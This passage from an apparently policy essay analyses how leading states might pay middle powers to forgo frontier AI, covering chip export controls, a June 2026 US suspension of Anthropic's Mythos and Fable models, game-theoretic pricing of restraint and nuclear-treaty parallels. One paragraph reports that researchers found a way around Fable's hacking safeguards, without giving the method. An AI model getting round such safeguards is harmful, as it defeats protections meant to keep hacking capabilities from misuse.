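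Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even when those are worse, and the sales help pay for better ones. China was already building up its chip industry before the controls, and its first big state chip fund dates from 2014, but its chips still trail. If they catch up, Washington will lose much of its leverage over China, and Beijing could also sell chips to other states that Washington had refused.

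Evasion is a more immediate problem. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that a Chinese businesswoman helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

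### Chip rules for everyone else

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted countries and companies that accepted its security conditions to have access to the best models and to large clusters of chips. The rule came close to offering chips as a reward, but the condition was security against theft and misuse, and states in the top tier would still have been free to build frontier AI.

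In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht found it puzzling that the affected countries reacted so little. The rule put India in the second tier, which threatened any plan to expand its computing, and split the European Union between tiers. Morrison Foerster, however, mentions protests from America's partners as well as from industry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Leicht thinks the immediate reason was a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates that the rule would have prevented. If so, the one middle power that bargained hard got the terms changed by offering money and energy rather than restraint.

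The withdrawal was only a press release. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS repealed most of the framework on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also imposed new limits.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. Johnson reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold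 is the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training.

For most close allies, the main new burden is therefore checking who their data centres' customers are. The rule lowers p for Singapore or Brazil by making their chip supply depend on licences, although BIS's stated worry is China rather than a Singaporean or Brazilian frontier model. Neither country has promised anything or received anything in return.

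### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was available to the public and had safeguards against hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and went mostly to vetted organisations. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that shortly before the release, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

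A letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, it had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. Its older models stayed available.

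Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

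Washington had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had said for years that using software over the internet was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

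G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), several delegations talked with Lutnick about a scheme that would exempt a few "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the leaders agreed to nothing binding.

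Washington eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as reserving the right to change that list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Fable became available again worldwide on July 1.

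No foreign government had provoked the order, and none seems to have been decisive in ending it. Leicht called the allies "mere collateral damage" of a domestic dispute. Because a country can't avoid the next cut-off by behaving well, the risk is hard to remove through negotiation.

### How middle powers responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to learn from the U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission complained that measures against real risks should not discriminate against trusted partners. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can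 unplug it.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models. She said in Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that a gap of a few percentage points might not justify an all-out race. By late October Canada was joining Europe's network of public supercomputers, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

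It is hard to tell how much of this the cut-off caused. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty plan on June 3, nine days before the order. The plan aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not settled who will pay. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, most of which must have started before the cut-off. The cut-off gave supporters of these projects a better argument, but no middle power has since committed the hundreds of billions that Leicht thinks a frontier programme needs. The responses fit the last row of the table, where unreliable imports mainly make near-frontier systems more attractive.

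The price of restraint would rise further if China also became an unreliable supplier. Many states could use Chinese open-weight models if they lost access to American ones. A government that expected both countries to hold back their best models would have a stronger reason to build its own, and would ask for more compensation not to.

### Controls compared with payment

The leading state can impose controls without the target's consent or years of negotiation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Controls also cost the treasury little, although chipmakers lose sales. The leading state doesn't have to judge whether the target is bluffing about its odds, because controls work either way.

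Export controls suit chips better than models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that such controls work only where physical goods pass through chokepoints and officials can track them, for example by serial number. Belfield notes that each item on the main international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

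But other countries control some of those chokepoints and can retaliate. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need. By November 10, six weeks after issuing its rule, the United States had suspended it for a year, and China had agreed in exchange to suspend its own controls (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

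The strongest chokepoint among the middle powers is probably ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips. Leicht calls restricting its exports "an appealing desperation move" that might not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU. ASML would lose its best customers, and Washington could respond on trade or defence. Chip factories could also keep using the machines they already have, so the threat would take time to work. The threat becomes more believable if export controls leave the government making it with less to lose. Even a small chance of retaliation can outweigh the compensation a state saves by using controls. If controls save it a payment of 10 but carry a 5% risk of retaliation that costs 300, the state loses 5 on average.

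Resentment can also outlast the policy that caused it. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. The Obama administration responded with reforms, but the distrust remained. Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expects the June order to do similar damage, even though it lasted less than three weeks.

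A state under export controls also makes no promises. It admits no inspectors, and it can keep hiring researchers and improving its methods while it looks for another supplier. If the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold each year, the chips it already has can do ten times as much a year later. When the controls end, it is free to build, whereas a state that had signed an agreement would break its word by building.

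### Controls as the default, access as the reward

A leading state could combine the two by restricting chips or models for everyone and lifting the restrictions for states that promise restraint. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work roughly like this, with regulation as the condition. In the last row of the table, a state would give up an option worth 25 to recover access worth 500. Even if it saw only a 10% chance of the supplier keeping its word, it would sign without any payment, because the expected value of access would be 50, twice what it gave up.

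The method is worse than these figures suggest. In exchange for giving up its option, the state would only get back what it had before the controls, and it would end up 10 worse off than if nobody had restricted anything. Its government would probably notice this and might refuse, for fear of inviting further demands. Some critics already reject much friendlier deals. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that tying European industry to American AI companies is a recipe for further capture.

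A less coercive version would restrict only the large clusters needed for frontier training and keep access to models open and dependable. That lowers p without lowering M, so the price falls to zero in the example and stays there. States also need chips to run models, so the limit would have to allow for ordinary use. The leading state would also have to make its promise of access believable, which is difficult after the fifteen partner countries lost Mythos in June, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced their access. Requiring advance notice of any cut-off, or approval by several members, would help more than another assurance from Washington.

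Chips are a more reliable reward than access to a model because they keep working if the supplier changes its mind. For the same reason, they are more useful to a state that breaks its promise. The leading state could limit that risk by delivering the chips in yearly batches, each on condition that inspectors had found no forbidden training run. A state that received 50,000 H100-equivalents a year and left the agreement after four years would have 200,000. That is a fifth of the minimum assumed in the earlier compute example, and the minimum would probably have risen several times over by then.

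## Whose restraint is cheap and whose restraint matters

A leading state that offers chips, access or money in return for restraint has to decide which states to make the offer to. A state that is unlikely to reach the frontier asks for little, but its promise also prevents little, because it would probably have failed to get there anyway.

### Value for money

Suppose reaching the frontier would be worth V to a state and would do harm H to the states paying for its restraint. If the state's chance of reaching it is p, the price of its restraint is roughly pV and the expected harm avoided is roughly pH. The payers then spend V/H for each dollar of expected harm avoided, whatever p is. A promise from a state with a 0.1% chance costs 1/200 as much as one from a state with a 20% chance, but it is no better value.

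Somebody also has to negotiate the agreement and send inspectors, which costs money however poor the state's odds are. If this costs k per state, then

cost per dollar of harm avoided = (pV + k) / pH = V/H + k/(pH)

The table uses illustrative figures in billions of dollars, with V at 500, H at 2,000 and k at 1.

| Success probability (p) | Price (pV) | Negotiating and monitoring (k) | Harm avoided (pH) | Cost per dollar of harm avoided |
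|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | $1.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $0.75 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 20 | $0.30 |
| 20% | 100 | 1 | 400 | $0.25 |

The cheapest promises of restraint are the worst value. If a state's chance of reaching the frontier, p, is below k/(H − V), or about 0.07%, the payers would do better not to pay for its restraint.

A price of pV leaves out what the state would spend on its programme, and including that cost can reverse the order. In the $60 billion example, the option is worth 10 to a state with a 2% chance and 170 to a state with a 10% chance. With the same H and k, the payers would spend about 28 cents per dollar of harm avoided on the first state and 86 cents on the second. The programme's cost uses up most of the first state's expected gain but doesn't reduce the harm to others. The payers therefore avoid the most harm per dollar by paying a state whose chance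 is just high enough to make it try.

### Restraint that would have happened anyway

These calculations assume that the state would otherwise have tried. If it would have tried with probability r, the expected harm avoided is only rpH. If a state has a 20% chance of trying and a 10% chance of success if it does, its promise avoids 40 in expected harm. The payers spend $1.28 per dollar of harm avoided if the state charges the full 50 for its option, and 28 cents if it accepts a fifth of that. If r is zero, the payment does not prevent any frontier programme.

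Payers will have trouble determining r. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that states joining the nuclear treaty had reason to seem uninterested in the bomb, whatever they were planning, to avoid suspicion. An AI agreement that paid for restraint would give states a reason to exaggerate their interest instead.

### Long-odds states that matter for other reasons

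The price of a state's restraint depends on what the state would gain from its own success, but the state may also affect others' chances of success. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the institute behind the draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, lists several ways in which states outside such an agreement could undermine it without being close to the frontier themselves. Companies could move forbidden research to those states. A few experienced researchers could do the same, and they could make a large difference because few people can advance frontier AI.

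Suppose a state has a 0.1% chance of reaching the AI frontier itself. If it stayed outside, it would attract a foreign developer with a 1% chance and expect to earn 1 from hosting it. Including the developer raises the state's price from 0.5 to 1.5, but it also raises the harm avoided from 2 to 22, so the cost per dollar of harm avoided falls from 75 cents to 11 cents.

That is a bargain only if the developer has nowhere else to go. If ten states would make equally good hosts and nine sign, the developer will go to the tenth, which could then demand a very high price. The payers could protect themselves by making every payment conditional on all ten signing, but any one state could then block the deal. They could also threaten the last holdout with sanctions. The draft treaty's "do-not-assist" rules address the same problem by forbidding members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip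 banned research anywhere in the world.

Leaving a state out also has a cost because, as the MIRI team notes, members have to monitor even non-members that pose no direct threat. If monitoring a state from outside would cost 0.8, signing it adds only 0.2 to the payers' costs. A promise from a state with a 0.1% chance of reaching the frontier then costs 35 cents per dollar of harm avoided instead of 75.

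Some states also matter because of what they sell. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American chipmaking and AI depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. A South Korean promise not to sell memory to states outside the agreement could be worth more to the payers than a promise not to build frontier AI. The fair price would be Korean companies' lost sales, which do not depend on p. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such supply-chain positions are valuable in almost every future they consider, so a state would be unwise to include them in a cheap promise about its own models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, adds that middle powers could evaluate AI systems independently and serve as neutral parties when rivals need to verify an agreement. The payers could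 buy those services separately.

Finally, poor odds may improve. If cheaper training and a halt by the leaders raised a state's chance from 0.1% to 5% over ten years, its option would then be worth 25, or about 15 today at a 5% discount rate. The expected harm would be worth about 61 today. A government that saw this coming would ask for 15 rather than 0.5 for a permanent promise, so the promise would be cheap only if the government were short-sighted. It would still be good value, because even if ten years of monitoring cost another 5, the payers would spend only 33 cents per dollar of harm avoided.

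### States that could pool their efforts

Five states that each have a 0.1% chance alone might have a much better chance together, because a frontier programme needs a minimum amount of computing power that they may be able to reach only jointly. Abecassis and colleagues say that a partnership would have a "much greater chance" than its members acting alone, but they don't give a number. Suppose the joint chance is 8%. If success is still worth 500 to the group as a whole, the joint option is worth 40. Valuing the states' options separately gives 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total, which is one-sixteenth of what the group gives up.

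The full 40 would be right only if the states were sure to pool their efforts, and Leicht expects they never will. If there is a 10% chance that they pool their efforts, and they would otherwise try separately, their combined chance is 1.25% and their options are worth about 6, still two and a half times the sum of the separate prices.

Who gets the money depends on how the states negotiate. The table assumes that a smaller group could still run a joint programme with worse odds, and that members would share its value equally.

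| States still outside the agreement | Joint chance of success | Value to the group ($ billion) | Equal share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 4% | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 1% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the payers approach the states one by one, the first will accept 8, since that is what it would have got from the joint programme. The remaining four now have worse odds, so the next accepts 5, and the last accepts 0.5, which is all it could expect on its own. The payers secure restraint from all five for about 16 instead of 40. They might pay only 2.5 in total if each state expects the other four to sign, because each would then accept 0.5.

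To get the full 40, the five would have to refuse separate deals. They could sign a pact to negotiate together, or insist that anyone who signs early also gets any better terms that a later signatory wins. The second arrangement would give the payers much less reason to offer a holdout more. Committing money to a joint programme would also help, because the payers would have less reason to doubt that the programme would happen. Each state would still be strongly tempted to make a separate deal, because the first to leave does much better than the last.

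The United States could also put pressure on members, as it could during a joint programme. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling countries that joining an American-led supply chain initiative was incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter was aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, and it isn't clear whether it was sent, but its wording could also cover a group of middle powers.

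If the group holds together, it still has to divide the money. An equal split is reasonable when every member contributes the same. When they don't, one option is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the group could form. Suppose one of the five supplies something the others have no chance without, so the figures in the table apply only to groups that include it. Its share is then 13.4, the average of the five group values, which is a large payment for a state whose own chance is 0.1%. The others get about 6.7 each.

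The payers may be willing to pay 40 for the group's restraint. If the joint programme would otherwise certainly go ahead, this would avoid 160 in expected harm. With another 5 for negotiating and monitoring, they would spend 28 cents per dollar of expected harm avoided. They could also buy a narrower promise that lets each state run its own programme but forbids it to contribute to anyone else's. In the example, this would remove 7.5 of the 8 percentage points.

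### What the nuclear treaty's weaker members added

More than 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only 31 states in the world are known to have even explored building a nuclear bomb. About 160 members therefore gave up an option they had shown no sign of using.

According to Verdier, signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries such as Mexico and Senegal access to American fuel for research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency also advises members on preventing accidents and protecting nuclear material from theft. Stafford and Trager argue that most of these states settled for civilian help because they were not close to building a bomb. These states benefited from terms that states with a better chance of building one had helped to win.

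Verdier doesn't regard this generosity as a mistake, because every separate deal has a fixed cost, and a common treaty can be cheaper than tailoring terms to states that would all accept very little. Verdier suggests that Saint Lucia would have complied even if it had been required to pay to do so. Uniform terms work best when extending the benefit to one more member costs little, as might be the case with access to an existing AI model.

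Scholars disagree about what the nuclear nonproliferation treaty achieved. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, sceptics argue that the treaty merely attracted states that didn't want the bomb anyway. The other side answers that inspections discourage cheating by making it easier to detect. No state has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left three years before its first test. However, Iraq came close as a member, before the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its inspections in the 1990s.

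Statistical studies haven't settled the question. Of 13 studies that CSIS covers, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated a 1.14% chance that a member would be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65% for a non-member. The comparison removes some of the screening effect, but governments hide their interest in weapons, so the two groups may still have differed in ways that Fuhrmann and Lupu couldn't measure. Their estimate is also an average effect, so it is little help in judging what Senegal's signature added.

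*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) provides the best argument for including such states. In its model, the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states into complying, and they could do this only because most others complied voluntarily. If pressuring one reluctant state takes 10 units of resources and the leaders have 50, they can deal with five holdouts but not fifty. States that are easy to satisfy keep the number of holdouts low. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands stresses a related part of the theory, that states hold back more readily if they expect their rivals to do the same. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War, including Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. His objection is a serious problem for their account of why the superpowers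 cooperated, but less of a problem for the point about the resources enforcement takes.

A good record also seems to encourage compliance. Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) that states become more likely to obey the treaty the longer violations stay rare, and more likely to cheat when violations are common. A state that never wanted a bomb adds a little to that record, though presumably less than one that visibly gave up a programme. Its membership in the treaty may matter more after a change of government. New leaders who wanted a bomb would have to expel the inspectors or leave the treaty, which would alert other states. An AI agreement could offer the same protection against a future government that wanted to reach the frontier, even if the present one had no interest.

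The help that members received may have made them more likely to seek weapons. Some studies have found this effect among states given civilian nuclear assistance, while Miller thinks the political effects of civilian programmes largely offset the technical ones. Giving a state chips and training for its AI engineers could likewise raise its chance of reaching the frontier from almost nothing.

The treaty has also caused resentment. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, and did not join until after the Cold War. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the members' latest conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the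 2026 conference*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. This discontent has made the treaty harder to improve, but the treaty has survived, and only North Korea has ever withdrawn.

### Is it fair to pay by odds?

Paying states by their odds gives the most to those that already have chips, engineers and money. With V at 500, a state with a 10% chance receives 50, one with a 0.1% chance receives 0.5, and one with no chance receives nothing, although all three accept the same rules and inspectors. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see a similar pattern in earlier benefit-sharing schemes, which have rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for example, poorer countries give researchers access to genetic resources but usually don't receive the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics.

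A defender of paying by odds could argue that the money is compensation for a loss, not aid, so a state that gives up nothing is no worse off for receiving nothing. That is reasonable for a short agreement but harder to defend for a permanent one, because many countries have poor odds today for reasons that may not last, and they would be giving up the chance to improve them. The paying states would also keep much of the benefit. If the agreement prevents 2,000 in harm to them, a poor country whose cooperation makes enforcement affordable could reasonably ask for a share of that gain as well as compensation for its loss.

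The obvious alternative to paying states by their odds is to pay them all the same. Suppose an agreement covers 100 states: five with a 5% chance of reaching the AI frontier, fifteen with a 1% chance and eighty with a 0.1% chance. The equal payment would have to be 25 per state, because the states with the best odds want that much. A cheaper compromise would pay by odds, with a minimum of 2 per state.

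| States | Price of each | Total if paid by odds | Total if paid equally | Total with a minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a 5% chance | 25 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 15 with a 1% chance | 5 | 75 | 375 | 75 |
| 80 with a 0.1% chance | 0.5 | 40 | 2,000 | 160 |
| All 100 | | 240 | 2,500 | 360 |

The agreement would avoid 960 in expected harm if every state would otherwise have tried to reach the frontier. Equal payments would cost far more than that. The minimum payment adds only 120 to the total cost, and even after spending 100 on negotiating and monitoring, the payers would still be 500 better off.

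Paying purely by need would also fail. If the payers divided the original 240 according to poverty, the five states with the best odds would get less than 25 each and refuse to sign, and the agreement would prevent less than half as much harm. The payers can use need only to distribute money they pay on top of each state's price. In the example, they could give the 120 to the poorest of the eighty states instead of spreading it evenly among them.

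Some of the extra help could lower countries' costs. The MIRI team expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and proposes that richer members pay part of the cost and do most of the early work. Help could also include access to AI, which costs the supplier less than it is worth to the recipient. But Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that few countries are ready to use the most advanced systems, so equal access would still favour those with reliable electricity and trained staff. Adan and colleagues therefore combine sharing technology and economic gains with building up poorer countries' ability to use them. Building this ability costs more than providing access to an existing model, and the payers would have to budget for it separately from the price of restraint.
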